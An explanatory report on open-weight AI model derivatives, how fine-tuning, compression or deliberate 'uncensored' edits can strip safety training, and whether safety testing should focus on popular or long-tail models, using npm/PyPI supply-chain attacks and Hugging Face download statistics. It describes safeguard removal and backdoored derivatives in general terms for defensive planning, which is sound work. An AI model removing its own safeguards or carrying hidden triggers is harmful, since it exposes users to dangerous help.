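# Popular Derivatives or the Long Tail: Where Safety Measures for Open AI Models Matter Most

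## What are open model derivatives, and what makes one less safe?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A chatbot's language model consists of billions of weights and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Others, including the Chinese companies Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and DeepSeek, publish theirs as files. Anyone who changes such a file and publishes the result has made a derivative. There are now hundreds of thousands of derivatives.

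Open-weight models disclose less than open source ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the formal definition of open source AI and found that none included the training data information the definition requires. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, argues that when developers share neither data nor code, their design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Those defaults include safety measures, and a person who alters an open-weight model usually cannot look up which dangerous requests its developer trained it to decline.

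Most of the sharing takes place on model hubs, sites that host models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, which held over 3 million public models by December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Each model sits in its own repository, a folder with a public page. In September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds. The leading open models reach the benchmark scores of the best closed models two to five months later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on advanced open-weight AI, stresses that developers cannot recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them.

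### From a release to a laptop

Suppose a company releases Larch, an imagined chat model with eight billion weights. At 16 bits per weight the file takes up 16 gigabytes. The company has trained Larch to decline dangerous requests, tested whether it does, and described the tests in the model card, the text that accompanies a model on the hub. Larch is the base model, the released model from which others make derivatives. (Researchers often keep the word "base" for a model that has had no chat or safety training. Here it covers both.)

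A small firm that sells software to clinics wants a version of Larch that is better at medical questions. It collects 20,000 questions with doctors' answers and continues training Larch on them. This process is called fine-tuning, and the resulting model, Larch-Med, is a fine-tune. The firm can upload a full copy with all eight billion weights, or it can leave Larch's weights unchanged, train a small set of extra weights that modify Larch's behaviour, and upload only those. The smaller file is called an adapter, and it works only when a user loads it together with Larch. The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) recommend the adapter as the default for beginners and list the exact base model and revision among the things its maker must document.

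The full copy of Larch-Med is 16 gigabytes, which is too large for many laptops, so a hobbyist rounds its weights from 16 bits each to 4. This is called quantization, and it shrinks the file to about 4 gigabytes. A nurse downloads the compressed copy and runs it at home with no internet connection. Three parties have now worked on the model, but only the company at the start of the chain tested whether it declines dangerous requests.

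Someone else might combine the weights of Larch-Med with those of a Larch fine-tune for Spanish, for instance by averaging them, without further training. The result is called a merge, and it has two parent models.

The records on Hugging Face follow the same lines. According to the site's documentation page, *Model Cards*, an uploader can name the parent model or models in the card, and the site then infers whether the relation is "finetune", "adapter", "merge" or "quantized". Naming a parent is optional, so a family tree built from these records omits every derivative whose uploader left the field blank. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and found that about a third had no model card.

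A model family is a base model or series together with everything derived from it. Laufer and colleagues traced one family that begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 146 derivatives. Five fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies came directly from IBM's release. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of those fine-tunes, so any loss of safety in either one could pass to its descendants. Across the whole site, the researchers also found that model cards, which document the models, tend to get shorter from parent to derivative and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

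Some real accounts work like the hobbyist in the example, but on a larger scale. Repackagers are accounts that publish compressed or converted copies of other developers' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes repackagers and fine-tuners as a new layer of intermediaries between the makers of base models and the people who use them. Unsloth, one such repackager, ranks third among all sources of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. This means that other people use Unsloth's copies as the starting point for their own. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests putting compressed versions in a separate repository, so the users of one fine-tune may be spread over several pages, each with its own download count.

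### Safety training, and two ways of losing it

Developers first pre-train a language model by adjusting its weights until it is good at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. The pre-trained model will continue almost any text plausibly, including a request for something dangerous. Developers then train it further by giving it example conversations to imitate, and by having people or other models rate its replies and shifting the weights so that highly rated replies become more likely. Safety training is the part of this further training that uses harmful requests, for which the highly rated reply is a refusal, meaning a few sentences that decline to help, perhaps with the number of a crisis line.

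Safety training does not lock a model against later changes. Refusals come from the same billions of numbers that produce the model's grammar and medical facts, and nothing marks which of them later developers should leave alone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add protections around it, such as filters on what goes in and out, and can close the accounts of customers who abuse it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own laptop has only the protections they add themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates the safeguards of open-weight models as much easier to remove than those of closed ones. Even a closed provider that lets customers fine-tune its model can detect an attempt to remove the safeguards and revoke the result, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, but the developer of an open-weight model can do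 neither.

A degraded derivative is one that behaves less safely than its parent. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose Larch, when a user in distress asks about a lethal dose, declines and offers a helpline, while the clinic firm's Larch-Med answers. All 20,000 of the firm's examples were questions followed by answers, and the training adjusted the weights only to reproduce those answers. No example penalised the loss of a refusal, so nothing in the training discouraged a general shift towards answering everything. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found experimentally that harmless training examples can be enough to compromise the safety of a chat-trained model. They call such changes safety alignment drift, a term that also covers a model starting to refuse innocent requests. A Larch-Med that would not discuss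 overdoses with a nurse would have drifted too, but it would not be degraded in the sense used here. Compression is milder than training, but it slightly changes nearly every weight, and a hobbyist who only checks that the copy still writes good English could miss a change in what it refuses.

Derivatives can also be made less safe on purpose. A safeguard-removed derivative is a degraded derivative whose maker meant it to stop refusing, and the maker often says so in its name, with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Some users are tired of a model that refuses to write a violent scene in a novel or answer a legitimate question about computer security, and some want help with a crime. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that numerous open-weight models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards or to perform harmful tasks. *A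 Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* estimates that removing safeguards costs a few hundred dollars in computing. The 2026 edition of the safety report treats it as somewhat reassuring that many users lack the skill or the incentive to do this. But that is less reassuring than it seems, because once one person has done the work and published the derivative, everybody else needs only to download the file.

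(Deliberate sabotage can take yet another form, the backdoor, where a derivative behaves normally until an input contains some hidden trigger. Ordinary safety tests are likely to miss it.)

A derivative that lost its safeguards by accident needs a different remedy from one whose maker removed them on purpose, even if both would give the same answer to the same dangerous question. The clinic firm would probably repair Larch-Med if someone showed it the test results, and its users don't know that anything is missing. Telling the maker of an "uncensored" model, or the people who sought one out, that it fails a refusal test achieves nothing because they already know.

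Use-driven harm grows with how much a model is used. If Larch-Med gives bad dosage advice once in a thousand conversations, a million conversations produce about a thousand pieces of bad advice. Access-driven harm requires only one capable and willing person to obtain one suitable model, for example to get help with a weapon. The number of users is therefore a fair guide to use-driven harm but may be nearly useless for estimating access-driven harm.

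### The head and the long tail

If all derivatives are ranked by how much people use them, the few at the top are the head, and the many below them, each with little use, are the long tail. The tail on the hubs is very long. Hugging Face's figures for the first seven months of 2026, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), show that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. This doesn't show how much of the total use the tail accounts for, since a very large number of little-used models can still add up to a lot of use.

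A standard way to describe such rankings is a power law, in which use at rank r is proportional to r^(−s). The exponent s says how steeply use falls as one goes down the list. If s = 1, the tenth model gets a tenth of the use of the first and the hundredth model a hundredth. With N models in all, the share of total use that the top k hold is

share(k) = (1^(−s) + 2^(−s) + … + k^(−s)) / (1^(−s) + 2^(−s) + … + N^(−s))

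The numerator adds up the use of the top k and the denominator adds up everybody's. Take N = 100,000 derivatives and k = 100, which is perhaps as many as a well-funded testing programme could examine with care:

| Exponent s | Use of the 100th model, relative to the first | Share of use held by the top 100 | Models needed to cover half of all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1/40 | about 18% | about 4,800 |
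| 1 | 1/100 | about 43% | about 240 |
| 1.5 | 1/1,000 | about 93% | 2 |

All three rows describe a concentrated market, in which the top 0.1% of models have far more than their proportional share of use. Yet a programme that tested the top 100 models would cover nearly all use in the last row and less than a fifth in the first. Estimating how much use such a programme would cover therefore requires knowing the exponent, not just that the market is concentrated.

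The number of models, N, also matters, but how much depends on the exponent s. If N rises from 100,000 to 3 million and nothing else changes, the share of the top 100 falls only from 93% to 92% at s = 1.5. At s = 1 it drops to about 33%, and at s = 0.8 it halves, to about 9%. When the exponent is below 1, newly published derivatives keep reducing the share of any fixed list, even if each one is obscure.

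Real rankings may not follow the formula among less popular models. The commentator Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found a shape resembling a power law among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026, but those are only about a thousandth of the models on the hub, and the same curve may fit the rest badly. Downloads are also only a stand-in for use, since the nurse downloads the compressed copy once and may consult it every day for a year.

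No one can test every derivative. New Qwen derivatives alone appeared at a rate of roughly 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research, while a laboratory testing one model every hour, day and night, would get through 24 a day. Testing the base model does not solve this, because a model that passed its tests can have derivatives that would fail them. A developer can also test what a hostile person could turn the model into, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. That gives an idea of how bad a derivative could get, but not whether the copy on the nurse's laptop still declines what Larch declined. If tests and rules can cover only some derivatives, which ones should they cover?

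## What does open-source software show about risk when use is concentrated?

The same choice arose in open-source software long before it arose for open-weight models. Programmers publish reusable code (packages) on public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone can upload a package, a few packages get much of the use, and nobody can inspect them all. Researchers have spent two decades counting downloads, tracing which packages rely on which others, and analyzing attacks, so the evidence is much richer than it is for models.

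### How unequal the use is

Most packages have hardly any users. *SpellBound* (2020), a study of malicious packages with names that imitate popular ones, found that about 94% of npm packages and 93% of PyPI packages had fewer than 350 downloads a week. Registries also count automated downloads, so a package below that level may never have had a human user.

The 20 most popular packages on PyPI had 33% of all downloads, according to *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019), but the top 20 on npm had only about 6%. Downloads are very unequal on both registries, but a team that checked the top 20 packages would cover over five times as large a share of downloads on PyPI as on npm. Use is also concentrated in the code people post on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) found that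 0.4% of Python libraries accounted for half of all library imports in posts there.

Packages also use each other. A package that another one needs in order to run is called a dependency. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) found that only 20% to 30% of packages, and fewer still in the Ruby language's registry, were dependencies of any other package. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that only about 8% of the roughly 125 million repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, have ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a "like".

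Public download counts don't show what software companies run. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science have therefore compiled censuses of widely used software. The second census identified more than a thousand of the most widely deployed application libraries (Linux Foundation, 2022), and *Open Source Usage Trends and Security Challenges Revealed in New Study* (Bly, 2024) reports on a third. Funders can use such a list to decide where to start, but it doesn't show how much use falls outside the list.

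*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, abstract quoted in Willison 2024) estimates that widely used open-source software would cost $4.15 billion to rewrite but is worth $8.8 trillion to the firms that use it, and that 5% of developers created 96% of that value. This is a strong argument for supporting that small group of developers, but it is weaker evidence about risk, because attackers can still get in through a package that saves firms very little money.

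### Is it a power law?

A testing programme that relies on a badly estimated power-law exponent can misjudge how much use its list covers. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) explain how to estimate the exponent properly in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. They write the law as p(x) ∝ x^(−α), where x would here be a package's download count and p(x) the proportion of packages with that count. This is the same law as the earlier ranking formula, with s = 1/(α − 1).

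The traditional way to estimate a power law's exponent is to plot the data on logarithmic axes and, if the points form a roughly straight line, read the exponent off its slope. *Inter-Package Dependency Networks in Open-Source Software*, an early study of the Debian version of Linux, used this method. When Clauset and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial numbers drawn from a power law with α = 2.5, a line through the histogram gave about 1.5. For a hub with 100,000 models, that error would change the estimated share of the top 100 from about 8% to about 99%.

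Their own procedure has three steps. The analyst first finds the value x_min above which the law seems to hold, since real data rarely follow it all the way down, and estimates the exponent from the n observations above that point:

α = 1 + n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

(This version is for continuous data; whole-number counts need a slightly different one.) On the artificial data, the method recovered the exponent of 2.5 almost exactly. The analyst then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and checks how often they deviate from it more than the real data do. If 10% or fewer do, the analyst rejects the power law. The last step is to compare the power law with other skewed curves, such as the log-normal, to see which makes the data more probable. Passing all these tests means only that the power law is consistent with the data.

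Open-source software only partly fits a power law. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* found an apparent power law only among packages with at least 10,000 downloads, with α = 1.44 for npm and 1.83 for PyPI. The npm figure gives s ≈ 2.3 in the ranking formula, which implies that the top 20 packages would have about 99% of downloads. They had 6%, so the curve must flatten near the top. A likely reason is that installing one npm package also installs dozens of others, so the download counts of the most popular packages rise together. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (2020) found that the number of packages that depend on a given package follows a power law with α close to 2, but the number that a given package depends on follows a stretched exponential.

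Use is very skewed, but an exponent fitted to one part of the ranking can give badly wrong estimates for another. Anyone deciding what to test would do better to add up the actual use of the top 100 than to infer it from a curve.

### How far one package reaches

A flaw in a package can spread to everything that depends on it. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) measured how far flaws could spread in npm as of April 2018. They mapped the direct dependencies among 676,539 packages and defined a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly. If a calendar package needs a date package, and the date package needs a text formatter, the formatter reaches both. The calendar's author may never have heard of the formatter.

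The average npm package had fewer than three direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting about 80 other packages. The five packages with the greatest reach could each affect between 134,774 and 166,086 others, a fifth to a quarter of all npm packages.

These packages have maintainers, the accounts with the right to publish new versions. Zimmermann and colleagues defined a maintainer's reach as all the packages that any of the maintainer's own packages reach, counting each once. To model a group of maintainers attacking together, they picked the one with the greatest reach, then repeatedly added whoever reached the most packages not yet covered. Twenty maintainers could reach more than half of npm. This method doesn't guarantee the best possible group, so fewer than twenty might be enough.

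The same concentration helps defenders. The researchers simulated what would happen if somebody vetted the most influential maintainers or packages, and counted how many unvetted ones an average package would still rely on:

| Vetted | Unvetted ones still behind an average package |
|---|---|
| No maintainers | about 40 maintainers |
| 140 maintainers | about 20 maintainers |
| 600 maintainers | fewer than 5 maintainers |
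| No packages | about 80 packages |
| 300 packages | about 40 packages |
| 1,500 packages | about 8 packages |
| 4,000 packages | about 3 packages |

Vetting 1,500 packages, about 0.2% of the registry, would therefore remove nine-tenths of this exposure. This is probably the best evidence for concentrating on the head of the distribution, but the averages treat all packages alike, whether a million people install them or nobody does. Vetting would also have to continue as packages change, and one new release of each of the top 400 added up to more than 100,000 changed lines to read.

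Attackers don't always target the packages with the greatest reach. One attacker gained control of the package event-stream by persuading its maintainer to hand over publishing rights. Event-stream reached 5,466 other packages, and 1,165 packages reached at least as many. Vetting the top 300 packages would probably have missed it, but vetting the top 1,500 would probably have included it.

### Attacks on popular and on obscure packages

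In September 2025 an attacker posed as npm's support staff in a phishing email and took over the account of Josh Junon, an influential npm maintainer, CyberInsider reports. The attacker then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together are downloaded 2.6 billion times a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Massive npm hack poisons 18 packages with billions of downloads* (2025). The added code targeted cryptocurrency wallets.

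People noticed the attack within about two hours. *npm Supply Chain Attack* (Harel, 2025) reports that the first malicious versions appeared at 13:16 UTC and that the community identified them at about 15:20, while CyberInsider reports that the security company Aikido discovered them at 13:16. The 18 packages normally get about 31 million downloads in two hours, though many of those would have been older, clean versions. The known loss was small. *all to steal a couple dollars* (TheJH, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, quotes the Security Alliance's finding that the attacker seemed to have stolen about five cents in one cryptocurrency and some $20 in others.

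Most malicious packages are downloaded far less often. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes an automated scanner that found 219 of them on PyPI, with a total of 39,420 downloads in three months. That averages about 180 downloads per package, or 14 a week. This is well below *SpellBound*'s threshold of 350, so many of the packages may never have had a human victim. It would take about 170,000 such packages to reach 31 million downloads.

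Obscure packages last much longer, however. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before anyone publicly reported them. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole login credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. That is roughly 200 downloads a week, still below the threshold, but one company's credentials can be worth far more than $20.

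Some of these malicious packages are also downloaded many times. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) analysed a sample in which a fifth of the packages had stayed up for more than 400 days and had over 1,000 downloads, and 18 had more than 100,000. All these samples include only packages that somebody eventually caught, so the true survival times may be longer.

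Popularity thus exposes more people, but for less time. In September 2025, the number of people mattered far more than the time. The loss was tiny in large part because of the attacker's choice of code, so it isn't very reassuring. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of the malicious packages attacked when they were installed. Code that ran on installation and searched for passwords could have done serious damage in two hours.

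### Alpha-Omega's attempt to do both

Alpha-Omega, a project funded by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, set out to cover both the most important open-source software and a much larger body of less prominent code. It began in February 2022 as part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. According to OpenSSF, Alpha works closely with the maintainers of the most critical projects, and Omega applies automated analysis to at least 10,000 widely deployed ones. Even Omega covers only a small part of the long tail, since 10,000 packages would have been about 1.5% of npm alone in 2018.

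Scovetta and Winser report that in the first year, Alpha funded security work at five projects, including Node.js and the Python Software Foundation, while Omega's tools identified eleven vulnerabilities. The scanning had grown by 2024. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 9,000 packages analysed and 75 bugs reported, or about one bug for every 120 packages; 30 of the bugs were severe. The report calls the overall impact of the early scanning efforts "diffuse". Maintainers of little-used packages, many of whom already worked nights and weekends, were reluctant to take on more work, and this was a bigger obstacle than money for scanning.

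Alpha-Omega responded by changing how it chose obscure packages. It started with one important program, Apache Airflow, and looked at all 719 projects in its dependency graph. Airflow's maintainers picked 16 of these to approach directly, and the effort progressed most where they made personal contact. This method reaches into the long tail, but only to packages that a widely used program depends on.

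It also paid for work on the registries and tools that distribute packages. Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, can now prove where and how every package in its official index was built. This covers popular and obscure packages alike, without anyone having to rank them.

Finding bugs has become much easier since then. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, cites a report by Anthropic that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 serious security flaws in open-source code in its first round of searching. Maintainers must still check each report and write the fix, and many can't keep up. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from AI and cloud companies to help them, and *Human Connections in a Sea of Automation* (Swillus) describes 30 paid security experts whom Alpha-Omega has placed in major software communities. Alpha-Omega has thus ended up putting people where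 the most software depends on them, even as machines became able to scan nearly everything. Its figures cover money, scans and bugs, but nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented.

### Where models differ

When a maintainer fixes an npm package, every project that accepts newer versions gets the fix the next time someone installs it. However, developers often lock their dependencies to particular versions, and earlier research that Zimmermann and colleagues cite found more than half of dependent packages still affected after a fix had come out.

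Derivatives of a model have no such route. Suppose Larch's developer discovers that the model gives dangerous answers about overdoses and publishes corrected weights. Larch-Med still contains the old ones, and so does the compressed copy on the nurse's laptop. The clinic firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning, the hobbyist would have to compress the result, and the nurse would have to download it. An adapter is a partial exception, since a user can load it together with the corrected Larch. But its maker trained it on the old weights, and only a test would show how the two behave together. (The missing route also stops attacks. Somebody who hijacked the developer's account could poison future downloads of Larch but not the copies already made.)

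Vetting a base model doesn't vet its derivatives either. The table above assumes that a vetted package stays the same when another package uses it. This is true in software, where the calendar runs exactly the text formatter that the reviewer read. But fine-tuning changes the parent's weights, so a clean test result for Larch is only weak evidence about Larch-Med. Checking 300 base models would therefore not halve the exposure of the people who use their derivatives. If the lesson about the head applies to models, it applies to the most used derivatives, each of which needs its own test.

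Software packages and models can also differ in purpose. Hardly anyone publishes a package that is meant to be openly unsafe. Malicious packages are deliberately unsafe, but they work by deceiving the people who install them, so 180 downloads means at most about 180 direct victims. People who download an "uncensored" model usually want it because it is uncensored. If 180 people download one, they might all be novelists, or one might be planning to hurt somebody, and the download count doesn't show which. The software evidence therefore supports putting most effort into the head where harm is use-driven, but offers little guidance where it is access-driven.

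A package or model is also harder to remove from circulation when people want to keep it. Even malware stays available after it is discovered, because other organisations run mirrors, which are copies of a registry. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found large numbers of known malicious packages still on mirrors around the world, and *Cutting the Gordian Knot* later counted over 4,500 on the major ones. Those copies remain through neglect, whereas a model with its safeguards removed has users with a reason to keep it and upload it again.

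## How concentrated is the use of open models, and how well do downloads measure it?

No one records how much open models are used, but Hugging Face records how often they are downloaded. Its summer 2026 report found that 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, as 华尔街见闻 reported. The hub had 2.96 million public models by then, so about 44,000 repositories received nearly all the downloads and the other 2.9 million shared 0.8%. Taken at face value, these figures strongly favour focusing safety measures on the most popular models, but they depend on what the hub counts as a download, and a stricter count shows less concentration.

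### What Hugging Face counts

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub measures downloads by counting requests for certain "query files" in each repository, with each request adding one download. The default query file is config.json, a short description of the model that most programs read first. For an adapter, it may be adapter_config.json. The hub doesn't count every file because a large model's weights alone may fill dozens, so one person fetching one model could be counted as dozens of downloads.

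The hub counts a download when software requests a file (a GET request) and also when it requests only information about the file, such as its size (a HEAD request). A program that already has the model on disk can therefore register a download every time it starts and checks for a newer version. According to Hugging Face, the public figures also include repeat requests by the same user.

Automated testing probably inflates download counts the most. Software projects commonly run tests whenever a programmer changes the code, often on a fresh machine that has to download everything again. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, whose tests download a tiny model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Testers have little reason to pick a better model when a tiny one loads faster, and Hugging Face (2026) acknowledges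 in its spring report that these tests inflate the counts of small models.

Download counts have other quirks. Many home users run models in GGUF, a format that packs everything a program needs into one file, and the hub counts every GGUF file separately. Copying a whole repository that contains Larch-Med at ten levels of compression therefore counts as ten downloads, though most people take only one file. A repository can also show zero downloads if it lacks a query file that the hub recognises, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* In another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users reported lifetime totals falling from one day to the next. A running total can't fall, so the hub must sometimes revise its figures.

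Together, these errors make the public figures overstate the use of small models inside automated software relative to chat models that people run on their own computers, where many derivatives end up. The nurse's year of daily use counts as one download, while a test server that loads a tiny model 200 times a day over the same year counts as 73,000.

### One download per person per day

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The logs count at most one download per user per model per day. They dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, since automatic processes or the developer's own visits could explain so few. That left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The roughly one million models they dropped averaged about 50 downloads each.

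Under the stricter rule, Longpre and colleagues count 2.2 billion downloads. Bourdois (2025), in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, added up the hub's public counters on 1 October 2025, only weeks after the other data end, and got 45.4 billion, about twenty times as many. Most of the downloads in the public count seem to be repeat requests by the same users for the same model on the same day.

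For their main results, the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This excludes traffic from old software that keeps loading old models for years, but it also excludes real use. Bourdois objects that the window works against languages other than English, in which people often keep using an older model because nobody has released a better-known one. For example, Bourdois expected CamemBERT, a French text model from 2019, to reach about 10 million downloads in 2025, none of which would count. The window also suits a study of market trends better than one of safety, because a derivative that answers dangerous questions is just as dangerous after a year. In a revised version of the study, Longpre and colleagues repeated the analysis with no age limit and with a six-month limit. Concentration still declined from its early peak and rose again in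 2025, but without a limit, old text and image models had much more influence on the results.

They summarise concentration with two measures from economics. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the models' shares of all downloads, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

It equals 1 when one model has every download and comes close to 0 when very many models have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight. The Gini coefficient measures how far the whole distribution is from equality. With download counts sorted from smallest (x₁) to largest (x_N), it is

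G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + N·x_N) / [N(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)] − (N + 1)/N

It is 0 when all models have the same number of downloads and approaches 1 when one model among very many has all the downloads.

The HHI and the Gini coefficient can behave differently. Suppose a hub has four models with 70, 10, 10 and 10 downloads. The HHI is 0.52 and the Gini coefficient is 0.45. Now 96 people each upload a derivative that nobody ever downloads. The HHI is still 0.52, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.98, even though downloads haven't changed. On a hub where most new repositories go almost unused, a rising Gini coefficient may mean only that people have uploaded more. It also makes no sense to compare the Gini coefficient of a shortened list, such as the 0.78 that Friedman calculated for the 3,000 most downloaded models, with that of a whole hub.

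### How much the head holds

The published shares differ in what they count and in how long a list they take as the head:

| Source | Downloads counted | Head | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 华尔街见闻, on the summer 2026 report | All | Top 1.5% (about 44,000 models) | 99.2% |
| Bourdois | Public lifetime counts, October 2025 | Top 1,000 | 77.9% |
| Friedman | Public 30-day counts, top 3,000 models only, July 2026 | Top 100 | 53.4% |
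| Longpre and colleagues | One per user per day, 2020 to 2025 | 2,875 models that were once in a weekly top 200 | 49.6% |
| Longpre and colleagues | One per user per day, models created in the year to August 2025 | Top 10 | 13.2% |

According to Hugging Face's spring report, the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. This looks like a misreading of Longpre and colleagues, who took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Because the weekly lists changed over time, they included 2,875 different models in total, and it is these that account for 49.6% of downloads. A testing programme that relied on the spring report would expect to cover half of all downloads by testing 200 models, when the figure is based on about 14 times as many.

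Bourdois's top thousand models account for 78% of downloads in the public count, while a group of popular models nearly three times as large accounts for only half of downloads in the stricter count. The researchers chose the two groups differently, so the comparison is rough. But repeated automatic requests probably go mostly to a small number of models, so a count that ignores those requests should show downloads spread more evenly.

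The stricter count also shows that a large middle group of models, which most people would call obscure, has almost as many downloads as the popular models. The 2,875 popular models have half of the downloads, and the million least used have 2.4%. The remaining 48% belongs to about 848,000 models, which average roughly 1,300 downloads each and were never among the 200 most downloaded in any week.

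Friedman's figures allow a check on the power law from the earlier sections. The last column shows what the ranking formula predicts for 3,000 models if the exponent s is 1:

| Most downloaded models | Observed share of the top 3,000 | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 24.8% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 53.4% | 60.4% |
| 500 | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| 1,000 | 89.2% | 87.2% |

The curve fits popular models fairly well, apart from a flatter top, but fits less popular ones badly. If it continued through all 2.96 million models, the top 44,000 would have about 73% of downloads, whereas Hugging Face found that they have 99.2%. Public downloads must therefore fall much more steeply among little-used models than among popular ones.

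### Half of all models, or six in seven?

The reports also differ on how many models are barely used. In the spring 2026 report, about half of the models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads. In the summer report, only five months later, the share is 85.6%.

The spring figure probably also comes from Longpre and colleagues. In their August 2025 data, the filter removed 1.03 million of 1.88 million models, or 55%. The hub has since gained more than a million models, and new uploads have had little time to collect downloads. This explains some of the gap but not all of it, because even if every added model had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have reached only about 71%.

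The conflict is clearer in the number of models above the threshold. Longpre and colleagues counted 851,000 in 2025, but the summer report's share implies only about 426,000 a year later. Owners do delete models, but they are unlikely to have deleted half of those with users. The larger count also ignores repeat requests, which should have made it the smaller of the two. The two figures must rest on different records or different rules. They support the conclusion that most models on the hub have hardly been downloaded, but not that the proportion rose by thirty percentage points in a few months.

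### What the most popular models do

A safety laboratory that tested whether the most downloaded models refuse dangerous requests would soon find some that can't answer requests at all. The most downloaded model in Friedman's sample, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads in 30 days. It is an embedding model, which produces no text and so has no refusal behavior to lose. Embedding models turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that a program can find other sentences with a similar meaning, and search tools use them constantly.

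Text-generation models accounted for only 17.6% of the downloads in Friedman's sample, and one of them, the small Qwen3-0.6B, made the top ten. Models for comparing, representing and ranking text together accounted for 28.4%. Bourdois found that, among the 50 most downloaded organisations and individuals, more than 45% of downloads went to text encoders, a class that includes most embedding models, and 9.5% went to the kind of language models behind chatbots. The seventh most downloaded model on the hub was one that detects pornographic images.

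(Such a model can still cause harm. If somebody fine-tuned the image detector and it began to miss abusive pictures, every website that relied on it would let more of them through. But a test of refusals would not find the fault.)

Downloads are also concentrated among small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights have 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion have 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. With eight billion weights, Larch would be in the minority on the hub but fairly typical of the chat models people run at home.

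Likes and name recognition are no better a guide to a model's use. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, collected likes faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, with over 13,000 in its first month, as 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) reports from the fall edition of Hugging Face's review. Yet no model from 2026 had reached the top 25 by downloads when Hugging Face published its summer analysis, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, one of the better-known releases of the autumn, had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November, as many as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gets in about seven hours at its July rate.

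Hugging Face's spring report cites research which found that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and tends to peak almost immediately after release. A list of the chat models people are trying would therefore need frequent revision, while the overall download ranking can stay much the same for years because older software keeps downloading the same files.

### Text generators and derivatives on their own

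A tester needs a ranking of derivatives that generate text. No one seems to have published one for the whole hub, but a few studies supply parts of it.

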